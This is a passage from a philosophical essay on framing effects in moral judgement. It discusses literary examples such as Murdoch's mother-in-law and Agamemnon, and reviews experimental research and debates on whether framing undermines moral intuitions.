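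Choosing between options when neither is better can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose the nurse decides to go and arranges for a replacement. Her manager then persuades her to stay, and she cancels the arrangement. A week later her brother persuades her to go after all, when it is too late to find anyone else. Each time she changed her mind, neither option was better than the other. Yet she has ended up going without a replacement, which is worse than her original plan on every reasonable weighting. She could have avoided this by refusing to move to an option that is worse than one she has already given up. So an agent with incomplete preferences can let the frame settle a single choice, but over a series of choices she needs to remember which options she has given up.

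It is also hard to tell whether two options are incomparable, because being torn feels much the same whether neither option is better or one is and we have failed to identify it. If going is better, the nurse who stays because her manager spoke first has done the wrong thing, however reasonable her hesitation was. Few readers of Aeschylus will think that Agamemnon's options are incomparable. If he finds both killing his daughter and disappointing his allies reasonable, it is more likely that he has given the expedition too much weight.

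### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Neither frame is better in the nurse's case, but sometimes a new description seems to improve on the old one. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch imagines a woman, M, who thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but common, unrefined and tiresomely childish. M behaves beautifully to D throughout and never lets her opinion show. Murdoch suggests that the couple have emigrated or that D has died, so that nothing in D's behaviour accounts for what follows.

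M tells herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and resolves to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and delightfully youthful rather than childish. Murdoch holds that M has done something morally important, although her outward conduct hasn't changed. Murdoch calls the patient and loving effort to see another person justly "attention", a word she takes from Simone Weil.

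The example illustrates Bermúdez's first two steps well. M receives no new information about D, and she may have remembered all of D's remarks from the start. By describing them differently, she notices something in them that she had missed. If M had been required to fix her description of the case before making any moral judgement about it, she would have kept her first impression.

The example of M and D does not support his conclusion. M now believes that her earlier opinion of D was unfair and has given it up, so she does not think D is vulgar under one description and refreshingly simple under another. To call someone vulgar is to find fault with her, so "vulgar" and "refreshingly simple" are not neutral labels for the same facts. M has changed her mind about whether D has that fault. Description invariance allows this change because it only limits how an agent may evaluate one thing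 under several descriptions at a given time.

Agamemnon would be like M if he had first thought of the sacrifice as obedience and then come to see that it was murder, replacing his first verdict with a better one. In Bermúdez's version, he keeps both verdicts.

### Seeing better and being swayed

M may feel much the same as someone who has talked herself into a convenient opinion. M might want peace with her son, or find it painful to keep disliking someone who has died. Murdoch acknowledges that M could be deceiving herself, but stipulates that she is not. Real people can't stipulate this about themselves, so they need some way to check whether it is true.

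One test of the new description is whether it fits details that the old one had to ignore. If D is refreshingly simple, we should expect her to have been as direct with the rich and important as with the shop assistant, and M can search her memory for examples. If M can recall D being blunt only to people of low status, "simple" seems more kind than accurate. This test is partly independent of the frame, because M's wish to think well of D doesn't change how D treated the shop assistant.

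Charles Taylor argues in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1993) that we can sometimes show that a move from one view to another is a gain, even without a neutral standard for comparing them, because the move removes a confusion or corrects an error. M can explain that D used to look vulgar to her because she was jealous and judged people by their manners. Her earlier view contained no comparable explanation of why D might look refreshingly simple to a fair-minded observer. But such explanations are easy to produce. A recruit to a cult also learns to explain his former doubts, as pride or his family's influence, and the more complete the doctrine, the better it explains them. The test works only if there is evidence for the explanation apart from the new view. M had such evidence, because she had good reason to think herself jealous before she changed her mind about D.

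Perhaps a more revealing test is whether the new description still seems right when someone reconsiders the old one. M can go back to D's rudest remark and still think her simple. Macbeth, by contrast, is moved by the frame of "bravely taking the throne" only while he isn't thinking about Duncan. Before the murder he lists the reasons against it: Duncan is his kinsman, his king and his guest, and has been a good ruler. His only reason for it is ambition. Lady Macbeth supplies no reason that he has overlooked. She tells him that he would be a man if he dared to do it, which makes his scruples look like cowardice and takes his mind off Duncan.

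Aeschylus's Agamemnon does something similar. Once he has decided to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia, his men lift her over the altar like a young goat, and he has them gag her so that she cannot curse his house. Martha Nussbaum, in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), argues that the sacrifice may have been the less terrible of his options, and that the chorus blames him largely because, after choosing it, he stopped treating it as a horror and began to treat it as right and pious. On this reading, he was at fault for coming to see the killing under only one frame.

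In both plays the favoured description suits the man who adopts it. Crockett and Paul (2022), in *Distinguishing self-involving from self-serving choices in framing effects*, argue that Bermúdez should pay more attention to this. They distinguish two kinds of choice that could produce quasi-cyclical preferences. In a *self-involving* choice, a person moves back and forth between first-person and third-person views of something that will change her life. Someone deciding whether to have a child, for instance, may find that her sense of what it would be like conflicts with the evidence about how other parents fare. In a *self-serving* choice, reasoning within a frame can be rational from the agent's own point of view but irrational from anyone else's, as seems true of Macbeth.

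We can apply this distinction to moral cases by asking whether the agent would accept the description from somebody else in her position. A manager who thinks of falsifying a safety record as "protecting the team" can ask what she would call it if a rival firm did it. M passes this check easily because her new opinion of D is less flattering to M than the old one. The check is weaker for self-involving choices, where a person may know things about her own life that an observer does not, and the observer's view has no automatic authority. It can also mislead people who are too hard on themselves, since they are tempted by the harshest description.

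### What several frames can do for a verdict

None of these checks is decisive, but all of them require the agent to compare descriptions. The need for comparison is the strongest part of Bermúdez's case, and it holds even if his quasi-cyclical preferences are irrational. Someone who keeps to a single wording will be consistent, but may never notice a reason that the wording obscures. For example, Gold and List's agent, who accepted one principle about certain rescue and another about certain death, would have to consider the disease problem under both descriptions to discover that the principles conflict.

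A person can collect a dozen descriptions that all favour what she already wants to do, so the choice of frames needs some care. An obvious safeguard is to include the description that the people who stand to lose most would give. Agamemnon considered the goddess, the fleet, his allies and his own grief as a father, but he had Iphigenia gagged, which kept him from hearing her description. No one can go on looking for new frames indefinitely, and when to resist reconsidering depends partly on what makes a commitment stable.

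After looking at an act in several ways, a person may decide that it is right, that it is wrong, or that neither it nor the alternative is better, or she may remain unsure. Any of these can be reasonable, and each is a single attitude that she can hold however the act is described. If she still thinks the act required when she hears one description and forbidden when she hears the other, she has two sets of reasons and has yet to weigh them against each other. Agamemnon can't act on both sets, because he can't both obey Artemis and spare Iphigenia.

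## Experiments on how far moral judgements shift with the frame

Psychologists have run many experiments on how often a change of frame alters what people think is right. McDonald and colleagues screened 3,613 articles and pooled the results of the 109 that met their criteria, which covered 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. In every experiment, people judged a moral case described either in positive terms, such as lives saved, or in negative terms, such as lives lost. The pooled figures therefore measure the effect of wording. Other researchers have studied the order and grouping of cases.

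### The average effect of positive and negative wording

Some experimenters asked for a choice and others for a rating, so McDonald and colleagues converted every result to a common measure called *d*. *d* is the difference between the average answers under the two frames, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

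When different people saw each frame, the pooled *d* was 0.50. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in one group gives a higher rating than about 69% of the other group. For a choice between two options, the effect is roughly the difference between 61% of people choosing the first option under one frame and 39% under the other. By the same conversion, Tversky and Kahneman's original figures for the disease problem (72% and 22%) give a *d* of about 1.2, more than twice the pooled effect.

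When the same people saw both frames, the pooled *d* was 0.67. This figure has a different denominator from the between-subject one, so it does not show that frames have more influence on people who see both. If positive wording raises ratings by 1 point on average, and ratings have a standard deviation of 2, a between-subject experiment gives a *d* of 0.5. A within-subject experiment divides the same 1 point by the standard deviation of people's changes in rating. If that is 1.5, *d* is 0.67, although the wording has changed ratings by the same amount. The within-subject figure is also less secure, because it comes from 19 articles, compared with 86 for the between-subject figure.

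The average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find a strong effect. Small experiments often give results far above or far below the true effect. If researchers published everything, a plot of their results would look like a symmetrical funnel, narrow among the large experiments and wide among the small ones. In McDonald and colleagues' plot, few of the small experiments found weak effects, and a suspicious number of results fall right at the threshold of statistical significance.

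To correct for this, they used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary experiments to the sparse side of the plot until it is symmetrical and then recalculates the average. Adding 93 of these lowered *d* from 0.50 to 0.22, which corresponds to about 55% against 45%. The method assumes that the plot is lopsided because results are missing, but it could also be lopsided because the smaller experiments used stronger frames, so 0.22 is only a rough estimate.

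Most of the evidence also comes from a single problem. When McDonald and colleagues compared 243 effects by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and another 91 from versions with different numbers or a different catastrophe. The original problem had an average *d* of 0.55, and the other 127 effects together averaged 0.46. Since the modified versions averaged about 0.53, the remaining 36 effects must have averaged about 0.3, even before any correction for missing studies. This figure is approximate because it ignores the different weights that the analysis gave to each experiment. Those 36 effects, which include the trolley cases, are a better guide to moral judgement in general than more results from the disease problem.

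Other differences mattered less. Students and non-students showed similar effects, as did people tested online and in person. Effects were slightly smaller when no lives were at stake (0.43 versus 0.51), but the difference was not significant and only 25 effects came from such cases.

### How many people change their answers

The difference between two groups measures the net shift in opinion, not how many people would change their answers. In the disease problem, 72% of one group and 22% of the other chose the sure programme, so at least 50% of people would have answered differently in the other frame. The true figure could be as high as 94%, if everyone who chose the sure programme in the first frame would have switched to the gamble in the second, and most of the others would have switched the opposite way. A smaller difference between groups leaves a wider range of possibilities. If 55%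 choose an option in one frame and 45% in the other, anywhere from 10% to 100% of people may be switching. Demaree-Cotton estimates that about 80% of moral judgements would stay the same in another frame, but this treats the minimum share of people who would switch as the actual share.

For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subject designs alone cannot measure the extent of moral framing effects. They tested four types of moral frame within subjects and concluded that the results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of *some* moral judgements. In within-subject designs, though, people who recognise the second version may repeat their first answer to look consistent, which hides the effect. Some people would also change their minds between two sittings even if the wording stayed the same. *How Stable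 are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) investigates this possibility.

*Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a study of 1,418 people with graduate degrees, about a third of them philosophers. Each person answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. One problem was worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths, in random order. On the first problem, about 39% of those who read about lives saved chose the gamble, compared with about 82% of those who read about deaths, which suggests that at least about 43% of people would choose differently if the wording changed. The gap nearly disappeared on the second problem, where an earlier draft, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing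 Effects*, gives figures of 56% for lives saved and 60% for deaths.

The wording still affected people who saw both versions, although the two groups chose the gamble at similar rates on their second problem. Among those who read about lives saved first and deaths second, the share choosing the gamble rose from 39% to 60%. Among those who read the problems in the opposite order, it fell from 82% to 56%. At least a fifth of the first group and a quarter of the second therefore gave different answers to their two problems. People seem to have compromised between the new wording and their first answer.

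### The influence of other cases

The best-studied order effect involves two trolley cases. Switch is the familiar case of turning the trolley. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. One person dies and five live in both cases, but people are much more willing to approve of turning the trolley than of pushing the man.

Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*, asked people to judge Switch and Footbridge in one order or the other. According to the percentages Demaree-Cotton lists, 94% of those who judged Switch first found it acceptable to turn the trolley, compared with 78% of those who judged Footbridge first. The share who thought it obligatory was 34% in the first group and 11% in the second. Order made almost no difference to Footbridge, where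 46% found pushing acceptable in one order and 48% in the other. Opinion on Footbridge was about evenly divided, so it could have shifted substantially in either direction.

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found the same pattern when they reanalysed Petrinovich and O'Neill's data. On a scale from −5 to 5, agreement with turning the trolley averaged 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when Switch followed two cases in which a doctor could save five patients by killing a healthy person. Those two cases got about the same ratings in either order.

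They suspected that the effect would be stronger if each case closely resembled the one before. To test this, they placed three intermediate cases between Footbridge and Switch, beginning with one in which a trapdoor drops the man in front of the train. Fifty participants judged all five cases, half starting with Footbridge and half with Switch. The table shows how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 6, that the agent should act. The last column comes from 100 other people who judged one case each.

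| Case | Switch first | Footbridge first | Judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Trapdoor | 3.24 | 2.12 | 3.40 |
| Redirect | 3.84 | 2.52 | 4.15 |
| Run Over | 3.84 | 2.52 | 4.40 |
| Switch | 4.08 | 2.68 | 4.45 |

People who started with Switch gave much the same ratings as people who saw only one case. Those who started with Footbridge rated the other cases lower, and most of them opposed turning the trolley in Switch. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, only three later approved of turning the trolley in Switch. But of the 17 who began by approving of turning the trolley, 11 later disapproved of the push.

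This doesn't quite match Gold and List's model, in which the principle an agent accepts first governs her later verdicts. Prohibitions seem to carry over to later cases, but permissions don't. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify forbidding something. Someone who rejects the push may think "you must not kill an innocent person", and then find that this applies to Switch too. Someone who approves of turning the trolley may never formulate a principle, and so have none to apply to Footbridge. They also suggest that pushing a man to his death may provoke an emotional reaction too strong for an earlier verdict to alter. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be right.

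With 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect on Footbridge. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked their participants to rate trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), and about 700 of them judged a version of Footbridge. On average, participants rated turning the trolley in Switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (*d* = 0.62). They rated pushing 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second (*d* = 0.18). So verdicts on Footbridge do shift a little, and approving of Switch first seems to make the push look very slightly better.

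Order also affects judgements about more ordinary cases. Demaree-Cotton describes an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron in which Nick sells Kathy a car and lies to her about a manufacturing defect. Among participants who first read the version in which the two were strangers, 88% judged lying to a friend worse. Among those who first read the version in which they were friends, only 66% did, and more rated the two lies equally bad. In the same series of experiments, 80% judged a harmful act worse than a harmful omission if they had considered the omission first, but only 50% if they had considered the act first. In both comparisons, as in the trolley cases, people were more willing to become stricter as they went along than to become more lenient.

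Judging two acts together rather than separately can reverse which one people consider worse. In *Moral preference reversals*, Justin Landy and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants in total. They compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save only a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they considered the acts separately, but the indirect killing as worse when they considered them together. Perhaps the number of people saved means little to them until they have another number to compare it with, whereas a direct killing is disturbing by itself.

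In a poster from the same project, Landy (2023) reports on 134 undergraduates who attended two sessions about two weeks apart. Their judgements were much the same whether they chose between acts or rated them, but changed considerably (*d* = 0.81) when they did a matching task, which usually means supplying the number that would make two options equally good. The matching task changed the question, not only the presentation of the case. Even so, someone with a settled view of the two acts should be able to express it either way. Landy infers that people sometimes construct a moral judgement on the spot.

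The choice of moral term also affects the answers. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people who read 15 vignettes were more likely to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words differ in meaning, so the answers aren't inconsistent, but it is hard to compare percentages from experiments that used different terms.

### Moral philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which cases were presented affected philosophers' judgements about as much as it affected those of other academics and of people outside universities. They used trolley cases and pairs of cases that contrast harming someone with failing to help. In one pair, someone snatches a life vest from a drowning person in one case and fails to offer him one in the other.

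The table shows answers from respondents with a PhD in philosophy and a specialisation or competence in ethics. The trolley figures come from Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (2011), and the others come from Demaree-Cotton's collection. In each row, the "worse" case is the one where the agent pushes the victim or takes something from him.

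| Judgement | Milder case first | Worse case first |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley and pushing the man are morally equal | 50% | 75% |
| Not offering a life vest and taking one are morally equal | 17% | 38% |
| Not giving oxygen and taking it are morally equal | 29% | 20% |

The first two rows follow the usual pattern, in which people who start with the worse act then judge the milder one just as harshly. In the oxygen case the difference goes the other way. It was not statistically significant among the ethics PhDs, but a similar difference (29% and 17%) was significant among philosophers as a whole. A tendency to become stricter can't explain that result, so it is probably not the only cause of these differences.

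The 2015 study, which included 497 philosophers, was designed to find conditions under which philosophers would do better. On the first disease or meltdown problem they read, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. These gaps correspond to a *d* of about 1.1 for the philosophers and 1.0 for the others, and the sample was much too large for chance to explain them. The corrected average of 0.22 is therefore probably too low for this kind of problem, even if it is about right for moral wording effects in general.

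Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other participants, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49. They were also less likely to rate the two trolley cases as equal. But wording and order affected their judgements as much as those of the other participants.

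Specialist knowledge did not seem to help either, though the sample was small. Among the 47 philosophers who claimed both expertise on this kind of framing effect and a stable opinion about it, 24 of 28 chose the gamble when they read about deaths, compared with 8 of 19 when they read about lives saved. This result also counts against Mandel's suggestion that people read "200" as "at least 200", because experts on the problem presumably know that the figures are exact.

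A minute and a half is a short time to think about a moral problem, and philosophers normally reach their published views over months of argument with colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by the result, and they still doubt that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose articles made the trolley problem famous, would rate the two cases the same when they appear in one order and differently when they appear in the other. Their evidence is about trained people's quick verdicts, which philosophers also often rely on when they appeal to a new case.

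Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on a wider range of effects, in an experiment they had registered in advance. In one scenario, Carl can make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Half of the participants considered whether he should make noises that would result in the swimmers "being saved", and half whether he should make noises that would result in the fisherman "being killed". The other scenarios included a version of the disease problem and one with a decoy, an extra option meant to make another option look better. (Adding an option changes the facts, so the decoy is not strictly a frame.)

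Across all five scenarios, the manipulations influenced both philosophers and laypeople, and the effect was not significantly smaller among the philosophers. The disease problem produced the largest shift. By the stricter of two statistical criteria, it was the only scenario with a significant effect among philosophers, while laypeople also shifted significantly in the shark scenario. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers have an advantage in simple cases of saving and killing. Wiegmann later acknowledged that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of effects they tested, though he would still bet that it is real.

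Experiments have also tested whether it matters who the agent is. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich used a story about Jim and the captives. Among non-philosophers, 53% thought Jim was obliged to shoot, but only 19% thought so when the story was about "you". Philosophers shifted in the opposite direction, from 9% for Jim to 36% for "you". With a larger sample, Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect of changing the agent in either group. They think the effect probably doesn't exist, and mention another failed replication. If they are right, the opposite shifts in the two groups don't need an explanation.

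### General principles and firm convictions

A philosopher whose verdicts on cases are unsteady might still hold steady principles. The doctrine of double effect is an obvious principle to test, because it is the usual justification for treating Footbridge and Switch differently. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect of pursuing that end. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after judging Switch first, and 46% after judging Footbridge first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, also encouraged people to draw distinctions, 70% accepted it. When both orders discouraged distinctions, only 28% did. Ethics PhDs were hardly steadier, at 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets these results to mean that many philosophers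 choose principles to fit verdicts that the order of the cases has already influenced.

That would be a serious finding, but it did not replicate in the 2015 study, where 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. Unlike the 2012 study, the later one had no cases about moral luck, and participants judged the disease and meltdown problems before they came to the principle, which may have weakened the influence of the trolley cases. For now there is good evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on cases, and much weaker evidence that it affects the principles they accept. Even in 2012, agreement with some principles did not vary with order. For example, 56% of the ethics PhDs agreed that killing one person to save others is worse than letting one person die, whichever order of cases they had seen.

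Judgements shift most in choices between a certain outcome and a gamble with many lives, where the wording changed the academics' answers by 40 points or more. Verdicts on turning the trolley shift less. The order of the cases changed the share of people who approved by 16 points in Lanteri and colleagues' experiment and by 36 in Wiegmann and colleagues' series of closely similar cases. Verdicts on pushing the man hardly shift. This is probably not just because people disapprove of the push, since nearly half of Lanteri and colleagues' sample found it acceptable and order did not shift their verdicts either.

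Nearly all of these cases are dilemmas in which somebody dies whatever the agent does, and experimenters chose them partly because people find them difficult. Demaree-Cotton points out that outside ethics, framing has little or no effect on strongly held attitudes, such as views on abortion decisions, or on judgements of things that are extremely bad rather than mediocre. She expects everyday moral convictions to be similarly resistant, but adds that this needs testing. Rewording a case of plain cruelty would probably change very few people's verdicts.

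## Whether framing effects undermine the justification of moral beliefs

Someone who learns that a different wording would have changed her moral judgement about a case may wonder whether that judgement was justified. In *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that many moral intuitions are not justified unless we can support them with an argument. He was arguing against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. His argument would count against three intuitionist accounts of what justifies these beliefs. As Demaree-Cotton explains, William Tolhurst thinks it is enough that a belief seems true to someone who has no reason to think it false, Russ Shafer-Landau thinks it is enough that a reliable process produced the belief, and Robert Audi requires a certain kind of reflection.

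It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified without inferential confirmation.
2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that premise 3 is true.
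5. So the intuitions that people form in those circumstances are not justified without inferential confirmation.

A person has inferential confirmation for a belief if she can infer it from other things she justifiably believes. The conclusion therefore allows for justified moral beliefs, but the confirmation may be hard to get. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, point out that Sinnott-Armstrong himself thinks nobody could begin to reason about an everyday moral problem without relying on intuitions. Suppose someone supports her judgement that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge by citing the principle that nobody may use a person as a mere means. She probably accepts the principle because of her intuitions about similar cases. If those intuitions need confirmation too, it is not clear where she could find it.

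### How often the frame decides a verdict

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but not the second. Eyesight sometimes misleads us, yet most of the beliefs we base on it are justified, so justification can't require perfect reliability. Whether a belief is justified depends instead on how likely it is to be wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees, and gives a 45% chance of error as an example of too high a risk, though he doesn't set an exact limit. He therefore has to show not only that framing effects exist but also that they are likely to determine what people believe.

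We can't simply count the errors, because people disagree about which moral claims are true, so Demaree-Cotton looks for inconsistencies instead. She says a frame determines a person's belief if that person would have formed an inconsistent belief had only the frame been different. She changes the second premise to say that intuitions are unreliable where frames are *sufficiently likely* to determine them. To keep the argument valid, the third premise must then say that frames are sufficiently likely to determine intuitions in many circumstances. Demaree-Cotton suspects that the original argument appeals to people because they see that one of two contrary verdicts must be wrong, and conclude that intuitions are right only half the time. That would follow only if each frame always produced its own verdict.

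Demaree-Cotton estimates the probability by comparing groups. In the story about Nick's lie to Kathy, 88% of participants judged lying to a friend worse when strangers came first, and 66% did when friends came first. She subtracts one figure from the other and concludes that the order had a 22% chance of determining a participant's judgement, and that 78% of judgements would have been the same in either order. She applied this method to 30 significant effects from published experiments. The share of unaffected judgements ranged from 60% to 96% and averaged about 80%. The average would have been higher if she had included the comparisons that found no significant effect, and lower if she had included the disease problem.

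McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that this net shift is not the chance that a given person would change her answer. Imagine that we could put the story about Nick to the same 100 people in both orders, without their remembering the first time, and that they answered like this:

| Judgement | People |
|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is worse, in either order | 58 |
| Lying to a friend is worse only if strangers come first | 30 |
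| Lying to a friend is worse only if friends come first | 8 |
| The lies are equally bad, in either order | 4 |

Here, 58 people judge lying to a friend worse in either order, 30 do so only when strangers come first, and eight do so only when friends come first. The totals are therefore 88 with strangers first and 66 with friends first. They differ by 22, but 38 people switch, because the eight who switch in the unusual direction cancel out eight of the others. Haidt and Baron's percentages are compatible with anything from 22 to 46 people switching. An order could plausibly push people in opposite directions, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that starting with the worse act had opposite effects in their life vest and oxygen cases.

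This correction has little effect on the error rate. If lying to a friend really is worse, 12 people in 100 are wrong when strangers come first and 34 are wrong when friends come first. The average is 23 whether 22 or 46 people would switch. If the lies are equally bad, an average of 77 are wrong. So we can't use the experiment to determine how reliable these intuitions are unless we already know which verdict is true. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, similarly warns against confusing reliability with consistency, because people can be consistently wrong.

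The number of people who switch matters more to someone who wants to know whether to trust her own verdict. If she would have answered differently had the cases come in another order, she has reason to doubt her verdict even if it is true. The chance that she would have also depends on which order she saw and what she answered. Suppose Demaree-Cotton is right that only 22 people in 100 would switch, all in the same direction. When friends come first, 34 people rate the lies equally bad, and 22 of them (65%) would have answered differently in the other order. When strangers come first, 12 people rate the lies equally bad, and none of them would have answered differently. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this variation but uses the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frames are influencing them. That is fair for assessing moral judgements in general. But someone who knows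 that she thought about friends first, and who rated the lies equally bad, has more reason to reconsider than the average suggests.

Demaree-Cotton also raises two worries about her own figure. One is that it might mean either that everyone's judgements depend on the frame about 20% of the time or that 20% of people's judgements always do. The second seems worse, because a person could then be wrong about many things without knowing it. Based on research on preferences, she suspects that the truth is somewhere in between, with some people more susceptible to certain frames but nobody immune to all of them.

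The other worry is that real cases may involve several frames at once. If each of three frames independently had a 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. But frames may not be independent, and some may cancel out, as when one colleague describes a case in terms of killing and another describes it in terms of saving. Demaree-Cotton knew of no experiments on how such frames combine, and McDonald and colleagues still considered the question open in 2021.

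### Learning from an earlier case

Most of the effects in Demaree-Cotton's survey come from the order of cases. In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Livengood (2017) argue that many effects of this kind are no reason to think a judgement unreliable. They distinguish *genuine ordering effects*, which remain after people have considered all the same cases, from *updating effects*, in which considering one case changes the judgement of the next. Someone who judges Switch after Footbridge has thought about one more case than someone who judges Switch first. If Footbridge brings to mind a principle that also applies to Switch, it may be sensible to apply it.

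Horne and Livengood describe an experiment that tested whether considering a case can change a more general belief. Participants rated their agreement with several controversial beliefs, judged a series of moral dilemmas, and then rated the beliefs again. The experimenters used one dilemma, Transplant, to change participants' agreement with one of the beliefs. They hid this belief among the others and labelled only the ends of the rating scale, so that participants could not easily remember their first rating and adjust it. People ought to become less confident in a principle after considering a counterexample to it.

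According to Horne and Livengood, the argument from order effects fails whether it relies on updating effects or genuine ordering effects. Updating effects are well established, but they don't by themselves show unreliability. There is less evidence of genuine ordering effects. For example, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect after all the trolley cases, so any influence of order on the answers was a genuine ordering effect, but the results were mixed. If we distrusted every judgement that was sensitive to order, we would also have to distrust memory, perception, testimony and careful deliberation.

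This is a good reply for some order effects, but it creates a problem for intuitionists. If people learn something from Footbridge that is relevant to Switch, those who judged Switch first hadn't yet learned it. Their verdict may have been reasonable at the time, but they can't be confident that they would still hold it after considering a few more cases. People who update may also learn the wrong lesson. Someone who rejects the push might adopt the principle "never kill an innocent person" when a narrower principle would have explained her verdict just as well. Horne and Livengood allow for this, since they claim only that a judgement's sensitivity to order is not enough on its own to justify distrusting it.

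The comparison with perception gives intuitionists only limited help. If two lines look unequal, we can measure them, but we seem able to check a moral intuition only by comparing it with other moral judgements. The comparison also doesn't apply to differences in wording. A person who already knows that five swimmers will be saved and a fisherman will be killed learns nothing more about the case from a description that mentions the swimmers instead of the fisherman.

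### Intuitions that weaken without reversing

Andow is willing to grant that frames seldom reverse moral intuitions, but argues that they would still be a problem because they change how strong the intuitions are. Suppose people rate their agreement with a claim from 1 to 6, and the average is 1.2 under one frame and 2.5 under another. Most people probably reject the claim under both frames, but less firmly under the second.

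In Andow's example, John has a strong intuition that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal right to them, and a weak intuition that the state should support people with certain disabilities. Jane has the same two intuitions, but the first is weak and the second strong. They agree on both points, yet they would probably design different benefits systems. If a frame could make the strength of John's intuitions match Jane's, it could change his political views even though he would still make the same two judgements.

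Even a temporary framing effect might have lasting consequences. Andow imagines a philosophy student whose class on climate change and future generations always comes straight after a class on reproductive ethics. If this order makes the claims of future people seem weaker, the student may dismiss arguments that would otherwise have persuaded her, and choose a different research subject. An influential article could also affect a whole debate if it presents a case in a way that makes an intuition seem unusually strong.

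The experiments that Andow cites are less convincing than these examples. In Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel's Trapdoor case, the share of participants who opposed opening the trapdoor rose from 52% in one order to 80% in the other, so many people must have reached the opposite verdict because of the order. The average rating was below the midpoint in both orders, which on its own suggests only a change in strength. But an average can fall because everyone becomes a little less sure or because some people change sides, and separating the two would take a within-subject experiment.

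Andow answers the suggestion that strong intuitions are safe from framing effects. We know that people's yes-or-no verdicts are more stable when their intuitions are strong, but this would be true even if frames changed strong and weak intuitions by the same amount. On a scale from −5 to 5, a frame that lowers ratings by two points turns a weak approval of 1 into a disapproval of −1, but only reduces a strong approval of 4 to 2.

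As a remedy, Andow suggests that philosophers rely on the direction of their intuitions and ignore their strength. If two intuitions conflict, philosophers could ask whether one can be explained away, or find out how many people share each. He doubts that they can ignore strength completely, because they may weigh intuitions without noticing. Ignoring strength would also discard useful information. A dilemma is difficult because there are reasons on both sides, and knowing that killing counts against an act and that saving lives counts for it does not settle which matters more.

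### Which moral beliefs are at risk

The third premise says that framing effects occur in many circumstances, and Sinnott-Armstrong then assigns a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general. Hebert (2013), in *Sinnott-Armstrong on intuitionism*, objects that the three studies Sinnott-Armstrong relies on are not evidence that all moral intuitions are unreliable in all circumstances. Demaree-Cotton makes a similar point by analogy with eyesight, which is unreliable for very distant objects but not for everything we see. Hebert adds that someone who reads the studies and does not see them as evidence for the general conclusion can have justified intuitions without confirmation. This standard seems too easy to meet, because people can fail to recognise good evidence, and the argument concerns what they *ought* to know.

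Shafer-Landau replied to Sinnott-Armstrong that he is certain no change of wording or context would shake his belief that it is wrong to deliberately torture, humiliate and rape a child. He is surely right about that, and his example refutes the claim that framing could determine any moral intuition. But a belief that withstands reframing can still be mistaken for other reasons. Many defenders of slavery were also certain of their views, and rewording the question would probably not have changed their minds.

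Sinnott-Armstrong can also ask how Shafer-Landau knows that his belief is an exception. If someone learns that nearly half of her old maps are badly wrong, she should not trust one of them just because she feels sure of it. She needs something that distinguishes it from the others. Shafer-Landau can reply that the experiments mostly concern close dilemmas, and torturing a child is not one. Sinnott-Armstrong would say that relying on that difference is a kind of inferential confirmation.

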